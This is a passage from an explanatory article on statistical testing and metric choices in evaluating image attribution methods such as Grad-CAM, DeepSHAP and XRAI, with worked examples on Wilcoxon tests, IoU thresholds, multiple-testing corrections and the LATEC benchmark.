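Here $\mu$ is the mean of the 100 repeated scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A true correlation of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.04. A true correlation of 0.4 gives about 22. The segmented version had a much higher ratio on the three datasets of large photographs and a somewhat higher one on the other five. A second measure, the share of noise, is the variance between repeats on the same image divided by the total variance of all the scores. It was much larger for the original version, especially on the large photographs.

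They expected this result because the number of possible pixel sets grows exponentially with image size, so 100 sets represent them less and less well. But the sampling error depends mainly on the number of sets drawn, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. A more likely explanation is that segments give a stronger signal, because removing scattered pixels leaves similar neighbours in place, while removing a segment can take away a whole ear or wheel.

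A metric can have a high signal-to-noise ratio and still be unable to distinguish two methods, for example if it gives every map a score close to 0.9. A paired comparison depends on the noise in the difference between two methods' scores on the same image, and using the same random sets for both methods can reduce that noise. Averaging over 256 images reduces noise of 0.1 per image to about 0.006, so noise is mainly a problem for judging a single map. Noise also lowers alpha, and the segmented version did have a higher alpha on the large photographs.

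### The Wilcoxon test on eight images

With the metrics chosen, Gevaert and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each method with the random map. Here is the test on eight invented differences between the scores of methods A and B (a positive difference means that A scored better):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.30 |
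| Rank by size | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

1. Ignore the signs and rank the differences from smallest to largest. The smallest, 0.01, gets rank 1, and the largest, 0.30, gets rank 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, which gives 28, and the ranks of the negative ones, which gives 8.
3. Take the smaller sum, 8.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a sum this small. If A and B were interchangeable, every difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs. In 25 of them the negative ranks add up to 8 or less, and in another 25 the positive ranks do. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 50/256 = 0.195.

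Different summaries of these eight numbers give different impressions:

| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.0025 | Which method has the better average, and by how much? |
| Median difference | 0.035 | How far ahead is A on a typical image? |
| Win rate | 7 of 8 | How often does A score better? |
| Wilcoxon p-value | 0.195 | How often would interchangeable methods give rank sums at least this uneven? |

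A scores slightly better than B on seven images and much worse on one, so B has a marginally better average. Someone who needs a good map for most images might prefer A, while someone who wants to avoid very bad maps might prefer B. The p-value only shows that eight images are too few for the Wilcoxon test to rule out chance, so it doesn't help with that choice.

The positive rank sum is also the number of image pairs whose two differences have a positive average, counting each image paired with itself. The eight images make 36 such pairs, and 28 have a positive average. The test therefore falls somewhere between comparing means and counting wins. Image 8 counts for more than any other image, but its rank would still be 8 if its difference were −0.08 or −3.00.

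### When a different test fits better

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the images are independent and that, if neither method is better, the differences are spread symmetrically around zero. People often overlook the second assumption. Suppose the eight differences each occur ten times, giving 80 images. The mean is still −0.0025, slightly in B's favour, but the p-value falls to about 0.00003, with A ahead in the rank sums. This p-value is strong evidence that the differences aren't symmetric around zero, which is correct, but it doesn't mean that A has a better average.

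Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, measured the size of this problem for search engines, which researchers compare by scoring two systems on the same queries. He simulated differences with a true mean of exactly zero and counted how often each test gave p < 0.05. This should happen in 5% of cases. The table shows the results for two levels of skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is 0 for a symmetric distribution:

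| Sample size | t-test, skewness 0.5 | Wilcoxon, skewness 0.5 | t-test, skewness 1 | Wilcoxon, skewness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 84.1% | 5.0% | 100% |

These levels aren't extreme. In real comparisons of search systems, about half had a skewness above 0.5 and about a quarter above 1. Skewness may be different for attribution metrics, but anyone with the per-image scores can calculate it.

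The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. It only requires the mean to vary in roughly a bell curve from sample to sample, which it usually does with enough images, even if the differences for individual images don't follow one. Many textbooks recommend the Wilcoxon test when the data don't follow a bell curve, and Gevaert and colleagues gave this reason in 2022. But in Urbano's simulations with 50 observations and a very high skewness of 5, the t-test's error rate rose to 9.8% and the Wilcoxon test's to 49.3%.

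Researchers disagree about whether to drop the Wilcoxon test. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) recommended it for search engines after a different simulation. Urbano thinks this may be because the simulation drew both systems' scores from the same model, which makes the differences symmetric. The dispute is partly about the null hypothesis, the claim that a test can reject. The Wilcoxon test works as intended if the null hypothesis is that two methods are interchangeable, but if it is that they have the same mean, skewed differences can make the test reject it far too often.

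*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) describes another option, the permutation test, which flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the mean and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For the eight images above, this is true of all 256 combinations of signs, so the p-value is 1. The t-test gives about 0.96. Both results are reasonable for a mean so close to zero.

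For a claim about average scores, the paired t-test is a good default with a few dozen images or more. A permutation test is useful for smaller samples and for other statistics, such as a mean that leaves out the most extreme values. *Time for a change* (2016) points out that the Wilcoxon test is robust to outliers, so it suits differences that are roughly symmetric but include some extreme values. With only five images, neither the permutation test nor the Wilcoxon test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. For a claim about the win rate, the sign test is the most direct choice. It treats each image like a coin toss and gives p = 0.07 for seven wins out of eight.

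Gevaert and colleagues switched to paired t-tests in 2024. Their main findings stayed the same, so the 2022 results don't seem to have depended on the choice of test.

### Which methods beat random scores?

In the 2022 version, most methods beat the random map on nearly every metric for MNIST and FashionMNIST (p < 0.01). The FashionMNIST results were less favourable in the 2024 version, with Grad-CAM, its relatives and several gradient-based methods doing clearly worse than the rest.

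On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three datasets of large photographs, the methods split into the same two groups. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP (a variant of LIME that estimates Shapley values for superpixels) did better on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines) did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the split comes from how coarse or fine the maps are, because the first group produces broad patches and the second produces fine speckle. Blurring the speckled maps before scoring them would test this, since the two groups should then score more alike if the explanation is right.

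On some datasets, simple gradients did almost as well as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which are much slower because they need many passes through the network for each map.

A significant result in these tests can reflect a small difference or chance. With 256 images, a mean difference of only 0.16 standard deviations is enough for p < 0.01 in a paired t-test. If the differences follow a bell curve, a method could reach this by beating random scores on just 56% of images. Each dataset also had well over a hundred tests, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The 2024 version corrects for the number of tests.

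Effect sizes could have distinguished narrow wins from clear ones, but the charts make this hard because Gevaert and colleagues divided all effect sizes for each metric by the largest one, so the best method always gets 1. Suppose two methods beat random scores by 2.0 and 1.0 standard deviations on one metric, and by 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The chart would show 1 and 0.5 in both cases, although the second metric barely distinguishes either method from random scores. Adding a method with a larger effect would also lower every other method's value. They scaled the effects because the raw values of most metrics have little meaning on their own. But the effect size in the 2024 version, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, already has a common unit and needs no scaling.

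The 2022 version is also unclear about which effect size it used. The text describes the median of the differences, while a caption describes the difference between the medians, and the two can differ. In the earlier example with ten images, the median of A's scores is 0.075 higher than the median of B's, but the median of the differences is zero.

### DeepSHAP against DeepLIFT

In the last step, Gevaert and colleagues directly compared DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which had looked very similar in the tests against random scores. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference image, such as a black one, and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepSHAP does this for several reference images and averages the results to approximate Shapley values. It has a stronger theoretical basis but takes much longer.

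On ImageNet, DeepSHAP's win rate against DeepLIFT, the share of images on which it scored better, was roughly 60% to 80% for most metrics. The two methods were much closer on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images for almost all metrics, so DeepSHAP's extra computation made the maps worse by these measures.

With 256 images, these win rates are fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval for a win rate of 60% is about 54% to 66%, and for 80% it's about 75% to 85%. Gevaert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the dataset, but the network and the image size changed as well, so its cause is less certain. Training the same kind of network on several datasets, and several networks on the same dataset, would help separate these explanations.

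A win rate is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of each win. It also needs a rule for ties, which are common with metrics that have few possible values, such as the pointing game. If A wins on 35% of images, B wins on 25% and they tie on the rest, counting only wins gives A a win rate of 35%, although A wins more often than B. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55%. Ties are also a problem for the Wilcoxon test, because most software drops images with a difference of zero.

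In their 2022 worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored better on most images for most of the selected metrics. DeepSHAP scored clearly better on IROF and on Minimal Subset Deletion, which measures how many pixels one must remove before the network chooses another class. They suggested that a developer might use only Grad-CAM because it's faster. That may be sensible, but the result on "most metrics" depends on which metrics they kept after the pilot. If they had kept two more metrics like IROF, the count could have favoured DeepSHAP.

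In 2024 they also compared Grad-CAM with KernelSHAP. Most of the differences weren't significant, and of those that were, some favored Grad-CAM and others KernelSHAP, so they kept the faster method. These results don't show that the two methods are equally good, which would require confidence intervals for the differences narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

### Testing against a fixed value

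A test can compare an attribution method with a fixed value, without a reference map or a second method. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) did this in *CASE* to test whether a method's map changes when the class being explained changes. For each image, they made one map for the network's most probable class and one for the second most probable, then measured how many of the top 5% of pixels in each map were shared.

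Their null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon test, so only evidence of a lower overlap could reject it. They tested six methods related to Grad-CAM, including their own, CASE. CASE removes the part of a class's gradient that it shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. On ImageNet, CASE had p < 0.0001 for all four networks. Grad-CAM reached this only for DenseNet, and its p-value was 1 for ResNet and VGG.

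In a one-sided test, a p-value close to 1 is strong evidence of an effect in the opposite direction. Grad-CAM's overlap for ResNet and VGG was therefore mostly well above 50%, which is a weakness if someone wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

The 50% limit is a matter of choice, however. Two unrelated random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels, so a method can pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance. With hundreds of images, a median overlap of 48% could give a tiny p-value, while 52% would fail. The median overlap with its confidence interval would be more informative than the p-value. Skewed overlaps can also make the Wilcoxon test misleading, whereas a sign test, which counts the images below 50%, would test the median directly.

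The result also depends on which network layer the maps come from. For DenseNet, Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, where all six methods passed. When they switched to the normalisation layer near the end of the network, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed, and the p-values of the other four rose from below 0.0001 to 1. Mask size matters too. The overlap for CASE grew as they raised the share of top pixels from 5% to 15%, which makes the same 50% limit harder to meet.

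Passing the test doesn't make a map faithful, because a method that drew new random scores for each class would pass easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the top 5% of pixels and used paired t-tests to compare the drops in class probability. For VGG, they report that Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM produced significantly larger drops than CASE. But in their table, the average drop was 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.132 for CASE, a highly significant difference in CASE's favour.

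## Thresholds and metric settings that decide the winner

The threshold and other settings of a metric can change which attribution method wins. To measure how far two maps overlap, Williamson and colleagues had to choose how many top pixels to count. Researchers face a similar choice when they score a map against an annotated region. The annotation marks each pixel as inside or outside the object, while the map gives it a continuous score, so they usually cut the map at a threshold first.

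### Cutting a map at a threshold

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). Rescale the map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1, and keep every pixel that scores at least $\tau$. Then divide the number of pixels that are in both the kept area and the annotated region by the number that are in at least one of them:

$$IoU(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}$$

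$A_\tau$ is the set of kept pixels and $G$ is the annotated region. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match.

In an invented example, a lesion covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image. Map A gives a score of 1 to 4 lesion pixels, 0.4 to 12 other lesion pixels and 4 pixels of healthy skin, and 0 to the rest. Map B gives a score of 1 to a patch of 20 pixels, 10 of which are on the lesion, and 0 to the rest.

| Threshold | Pixels kept by A | IoU of A | Pixels kept by B | IoU of B |
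|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 (16 on the lesion) | 16/24 = 0.67 | 20 (10 on the lesion) | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 (all on the lesion) | 4/20 = 0.20 | 20 (10 on the lesion) | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 4 (all on the lesion) | 4/20 = 0.20 | 20 (10 on the lesion) | 10/30 = 0.33 |

A wins at 0.3 and loses at 0.5 and 0.7. Plotting the IoU against the threshold and taking the area under the curve avoids picking one threshold. A's IoU is 0.67 up to a threshold of 0.4 and 0.20 from there to 1, so its area is 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.39. B's area is 0.33, so A wins.

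### Seven methods on skin lesions

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, applied this idea to HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions. A ResNet-18 classified the lesions as melanoma or not, and Aksoy scored seven attribution methods on 500 test images against outlines of the lesions. Four were versions of Integrated Gradients: the plain version, SmoothGrad (which averages maps over noisy copies of the image), Blur (which starts from a blurred image instead of a black one) and Guided (which follows a path chosen to avoid noisy gradients). The others were Grad-CAM, LIME and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions.

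Aksoy computed the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the curve. The table shows the averages over the 500 images, with each method's rank in brackets:

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | 0.184 (1) |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0.141 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | 0.117 (3) |
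| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | 0.115 (4) |
| Blur | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | 0.098 (5) |
| Guided | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | 0.097 (6) |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | 0.061 (7) |

LIME rises from fourth place to first as the threshold goes up. The gradient-based maps do best at low thresholds, probably because they have a few very bright pixels. After rescaling, most of their other pixels are far below 0.5, so a higher threshold leaves little of the map.

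Plain Integrated Gradients ranks last at all three thresholds and by area. Its IoU falls by 0.07 between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, while XRAI's falls by 0.13. Its area is 33% lower than its IoU at 0.3 and 203% higher than its IoU at 0.7, a range of 236 percentage points. The abstract states that the choice of threshold can "alter rankings by over 200 percentage points", but that figure describes these relative differences in score, not changes in rank.

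LIME's IoU is the same at every threshold, which can happen only if practically every pixel value is close to 0 or 1. Aksoy attributes the constant IoU to LIME's superpixels, but superpixels with different scores would drop out at different thresholds. The software had probably already reduced each LIME map to a set of selected superpixels. If so, the number of superpixels to select is another threshold, and taking the area under the IoU curve doesn't remove it.

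### What the area still depends on

The area also depends on how a method scales its scores. Squaring all the scores in the two invented maps keeps the pixels in the same order, but A's scores of 0.4 become 0.16, and its area falls to 0.16 × 0.67 + 0.84 × 0.20 = 0.27. B's scores are all 0 or 1, so its area stays at 0.33, and B now wins.

The area under a precision–recall curve avoids this problem. Precision is the share of kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so squaring the scores changes the threshold at which a point appears but not the curve. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed this measure for images with outlined objects.

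Choe and colleagues had found a similar problem in weakly supervised localization, where a network trained only on class labels has to find the object. The standard method was class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Later methods had reportedly raised its localization accuracy on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%. But many papers used one fixed threshold, usually 0.2, to draw the boxes, and some newer methods spread their scores over more of the object, which gives a larger box at the same threshold. Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold and the same annotated images for tuning. The best of the five newer methods then beat class activation mapping by only 0.2 percentage points, averaged over three datasets and three networks.

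*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) also uses the best threshold for each method, found by trying values in steps of 0.05. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that finding this threshold requires the annotated boxes, so the results overestimate performance in practice. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict how well a method will work for a user who has no boxes. It matters less for comparing maps, because every method's threshold is chosen using the boxes.

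Another option is to keep a fixed number of pixels from every map. This also makes the scale irrelevant, but the number still has to be chosen. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) used the number of pixels in the object, which is intuitive, and found that the IoU of one map varied a lot when that number was changed.

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) compared continuous versions of four localization metrics with versions that keep only the top 10% of pixels. The paper mainly studied which type of annotation suits each method, but its tables also allow a comparison of the methods. On brain scans with outlined tumours, Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM combined with a finer gradient map) had the best average over the four metrics with continuous maps, while Grad-CAM did best with the top 10%. On artificial 3D shapes, Integrated Gradients ranked first of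 four methods with continuous maps but third with the top 10%. Thresholding may not explain all of these changes, because the two versions of one metric also measure distance differently.

In the study by Karagoz and colleagues, the metrics differed in how sensitive they were to the threshold. Pointing game scores hardly changed, since the metric uses only the highest point of the map. IoU was moderately sensitive, and the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the pixels farthest from a match, was the most sensitive. The researchers recommend reporting how stable the results are across thresholds.

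The scores may be poor even when the ranking is stable. A map that marked almost the whole image would have an IoU equal to the share of the image that the lesion covers. The lesions that Aksoy classed as large cover at least 14.4% of the image, and the thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95, so such a map would get an area of at least 0.9 × 0.144 = 0.13 on each of them. On large lesions, plain Integrated Gradients averaged 0.087, Blur 0.096 and Guided 0.121, all below 0.13. Including such a map as a reference would have shown this, but the study didn't include one.

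### Reading the test table

Aksoy compared the areas of every pair of methods with the Wilcoxon test. The effect size is the median of the differences between the two methods on the same image:

| Comparison | p-value | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI and plain Integrated Gradients | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸³ | 0.108 |
| XRAI and SmoothGrad | 4.1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.044 |
| XRAI and Grad-CAM | 9.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.063 |
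| XRAI and LIME | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.039 |
| Blur and Guided | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad | 0.156 | −0.013 |

The p-value of 10⁻⁸³ mostly reflects how consistently XRAI won, not how large the differences were. The Wilcoxon test uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, so dividing them all by 100 would leave the p-value unchanged. With 500 images and the normal approximation, the lowest possible p-value is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸³, reached when one method wins on every image. The reported value is so close to this limit that XRAI must have won on at least 98% of the images.

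The p-values don't rank the differences by size. XRAI has a larger median lead over Grad-CAM than over SmoothGrad, but the p-value for the Grad-CAM comparison is also larger. Grad-CAM's scores vary more from image to image, which probably makes XRAI's lead over it less consistent.

Aksoy also describes XRAI as 204% better than plain Integrated Gradients, based on mean areas of 0.184 and 0.061, a difference of 0.124. The percentage is large because the lower score is close to zero. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a 100% improvement, while going from 0.70 to 0.80 is only 14%, although the second increase is ten times as large. The highest possible area here is 0.9. XRAI falls short of it by 0.716 and plain Integrated Gradients by 0.839, so XRAI's shortfall is only 15% smaller. Reporting the absolute difference with both scores and the highest possible score is clearer.

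For the last two pairs in the table, Aksoy suggests that the apparent differences in ranking may be noise. But the breakdown by lesion size shows large differences in opposite directions:

| Method | Small lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.171 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| Blur | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Guided | 0.070 | 0.121 |

SmoothGrad is better than Grad-CAM on small lesions and worse on large ones. The ranking of Blur and Guided also reverses between small and large lesions. All four differences are at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, even when the standard errors are calculated as if the scores came from different images. The differences cancelled out across lesion sizes, which is part of why the overall tests didn't distinguish the methods in either pair.

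The breakdown also weakens the claim that XRAI is clearly best on small lesions. Its average there is 0.106, which is 0.010 above Blur's, or only 1.2 standard errors by the same rough calculation.

### Correcting for many tests

Seven methods make 21 pairs. If no two methods differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. Aksoy therefore used the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes the procedure. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20:

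1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Since 0.004 is lower, it is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Since 0.015 is lower, it is significant too.
4. Compare the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025. Since 0.03 is higher, stop. Neither 0.03 nor 0.20 is significant.

Without a correction, three of the four results would count as significant. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0125, so only the first result would count. Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results. It also works when the tests aren't independent, as in Aksoy's study, where each method appears in six pairs.

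Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if they test the wrong hypothesis. Aksoy also tested whether each method's area differed from its IoU at each of the 19 thresholds. All 133 tests were significant after the Holm correction, including those for LIME, whose IoU doesn't change with the threshold. LIME's area is 10% lower than its IoU only because the area is the IoU multiplied by 0.9, the width of the threshold range, so the LIME tests detected a feature of the formula.

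Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. Suppose a paper compares methods A and B on five metrics.

The claim that A is better on at least one metric needs a correction for multiple testing. If the methods don't differ, five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p < 0.05. Drug trials have the same problem. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the US Food and Drug Administration warns about trials with two endpoints (outcomes such as survival or pain) in which success on either one is enough for the trial to succeed.

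The claim "A is better on every metric" needs no correction for multiple testing, but every test must be significant in A's favour. If A isn't better on some metric, the claim would be made only if that metric's test gave a false positive, and the chance of that is at most 5%. FDA guidance likewise separates trials that must succeed on all their main endpoints from those that need an adjustment. Requiring every test to be significant makes real advantages easier to miss. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

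A paper can also make five separate claims, one per metric. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that these claims need no correction for multiple testing, because each conclusion rests on its own test. This is reasonable if the paper gives all five results equal weight. If only one result is significant and the paper puts it in the abstract, readers will take it as a claim about "at least one metric", and the paper then needs the correction.

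### Choosing settings that favour a method

These corrections cover the tests that a paper reports, but a researcher may also have tried several settings and reported only one. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much the choice of settings can change the results. They used deletion to score plain gradients, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They tested 18 combinations of three settings, all within the range that published papers use: the number of pixels removed per step (three options), the masking rule (two kinds of noise or a blur) and whether to normalise the map's scores first.

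On MNIST's handwritten digits, replacing uniform noise with a blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured each method, by comparing its score with the sum of the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of tiny chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win (lower is better):

| Settings | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
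|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The last two wins are narrow, at about 0.4 each, and the table has no standard errors. With 500 images, some of these leads could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain LRP's drop from first place to a distant last.

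They found less room for manipulation on ImageNet, where gradients won under the default settings and in all three searches. But gradients had the worst average rank over all 18 combinations, so other methods must have won under many of them. The search missed these wins because it maximised the sum of the other two scores minus the favoured method's score, which can be high simply because all three scores are high, even if the favoured method loses. Searching directly for a win would have found more ways to change the result.

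### Does averaging over settings remove the choice?

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed the Mean Resilience Rank. Rank the methods under every combination of settings, from 0 for the best to $M - 1$ for the worst of $M$ methods, divide by $M$ and take the average:

$$MRR(m) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{R_s(m)}{M}$$

$S$ is the set of combinations and $R_s(m)$ is the rank of method $m$ under combination $s$. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41. With three methods, the scores should add up to 1, and a method that did as well as the others would score 0.33, so LRP and KernelSHAP are nearly equal. The three scores for PneumoniaMNIST add up to only 0.91, so at least one figure in the table must be wrong.

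Averaging makes it harder to win with one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to average. Two of the three masking rules in this study were kinds of noise, so noise counted twice as much as blurring. If method A wins with the blur and method B wins with both kinds of noise, B has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67 (first place counts as 1). If the study added two more strengths of blur and A won on both, A would have the better average, 1.4 against 1.6. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, because it gives people more settings to choose from.

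The choice of thresholds can also change the ranking. In Aksoy's study, SmoothGrad is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM by area, and Blur is slightly ahead of Guided. Averaging the IoU over only the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 reverses both orders, with Grad-CAM ahead of SmoothGrad by 0.126 to 0.120 and Guided ahead of Blur by 0.090 to 0.089. XRAI ranks first both ways, so its lead is less sensitive to the choice of thresholds.

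Averaging over settings is most useful when there is no good reason to prefer one setting and the researchers fixed the list before seeing the results. Readers also need the result for each setting, because a method that always comes second can have the same average rank as one that alternates between first and third. Sometimes the intended use favors one setting. If a program shows doctors only the top 10% of pixels, the score at that threshold matters more to them than an average over thresholds they will never see.

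## Combining twenty metrics in the LATEC benchmark

Papers on attribution methods usually report several metrics, but a reader choosing a method wants to know which one is best overall. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied this problem with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. They left out localization because it needs annotated objects.

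The LATEC paper criticises other papers for using only a few metrics, because the choice of metrics can then determine which method ranks first. It also criticises them for averaging the rescaled scores, which hides disagreement between the metrics.

### From 378,000 scores to one table of ranks

LATEC covers images, 3D medical scans ("volumes") and point clouds, which are sets of points that outline a 3D object. It uses three datasets for each kind of data and three networks for each dataset, two convolutional and one Transformer. Three of the 17 methods don't work on the convolutional networks because they use a Transformer's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input draws on the others. Each image dataset therefore has 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairs of method and network, which gives 2,700 combinations across three datasets and 20 metrics. Volumes also have 2,700, and point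 clouds have 2,160 because Klein and colleagues left out Grad-CAM and two related methods. Each of these 7,560 combinations has 50 scores, one per image, volume or point cloud.

To get from scores to ranks for one kind of data, they:

1. rescaled the scores of each metric;
2. took the median of the 50 scores for each combination of method, metric, dataset and network;
3. averaged these medians over the datasets and networks, which left one number per method and metric;
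4. ranked the methods separately on each metric, with 1 as the best;
5. calculated the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

The medians keep a few extreme images from dominating, but a method that fails badly on a third of the images can have the same median as one that never does. Ranks make metrics with different units comparable but discard the size of every difference. They also don't reflect the uncertainty from using only 50 images. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of a median of 50 is about 0.18 standard deviations, which is enough to swap the ranks of methods with similar scores.

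Klein and colleagues also changed a metric's settings if its scores hardly distinguished the methods. They did this before calculating any ranks, so they couldn't see which method would come first. But choosing settings that separate the methods can make a metric seem better at distinguishing them than it usually is.

### How much do the metrics disagree?

LATEC also reports how much the metrics disagree about each method, measured by the standard deviation of the method's ranks. This would be 0 if all metrics gave the method the same rank, and about $\sqrt{(17^2-1)/12} = 4.9$ if every metric ranked the 17 methods at random.

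The table shows the robustness ranks of five methods on images. The local Lipschitz estimate, like Max-Sensitivity, measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Continuity tests whether similar images get similar maps. The three relative stability metrics compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the output and the network's internal representation, respectively.

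| Metric | Expected Gradients | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 7 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Continuity | 6 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| Relative stability, input | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Relative stability, output | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Relative stability, representation | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
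| Mean rank | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| Median rank | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Integrated Gradients has a mean rank of 8.3, which suggests a middling performance, but it ranks first on two metrics and 11th to 13th on the other four. LIME's ranks have a standard deviation of 4.7, close to the value for random ranks, yet LIME ranks last or second to last on five of the six metrics. Its good rank on continuity causes nearly all of the spread. The standard deviation can't distinguish one outlier from a real split between metrics, so readers also need the individual ranks.

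Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agree more than chance would predict. For every method, dataset and network, they used a one-sided Levene test, which compares variances, to check whether the method's ranks varied less than random ranks, with a significance threshold of 0.1. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for gradient × input, Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image and measures the drop in the class score.

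The 27% probably overstates the agreement for those four methods, because it is an average weighted by the number of metrics and the three complexity metrics almost always agree. If they agreed in every case, they would contribute 15 of the 27 percentage points, and the faithfulness and robustness metrics would agree in only about 14% of cases. With a threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce about 10%.

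Some of the disagreement comes from how the metrics alter the image. Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, a faithfulness metric that removes whole patches, as occlusion does. It ranks 12th to 16th on insertion, deletion and pixel flipping, which change a small number of pixels at a time.

Other metrics disagree because researchers designed one to correct a fault in another. For example, ROAD, a deletion test by Rong and colleagues, fills in removed pixels from their neighbours to keep the image looking natural. Its rankings correlated negatively with those from insertion, deletion and pixel flipping. If ROAD does fix a fault in the older tests, averaging it with them reintroduces that fault. Choosing one version and explaining the choice would be better.

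### Expected Gradients and the complexity metrics

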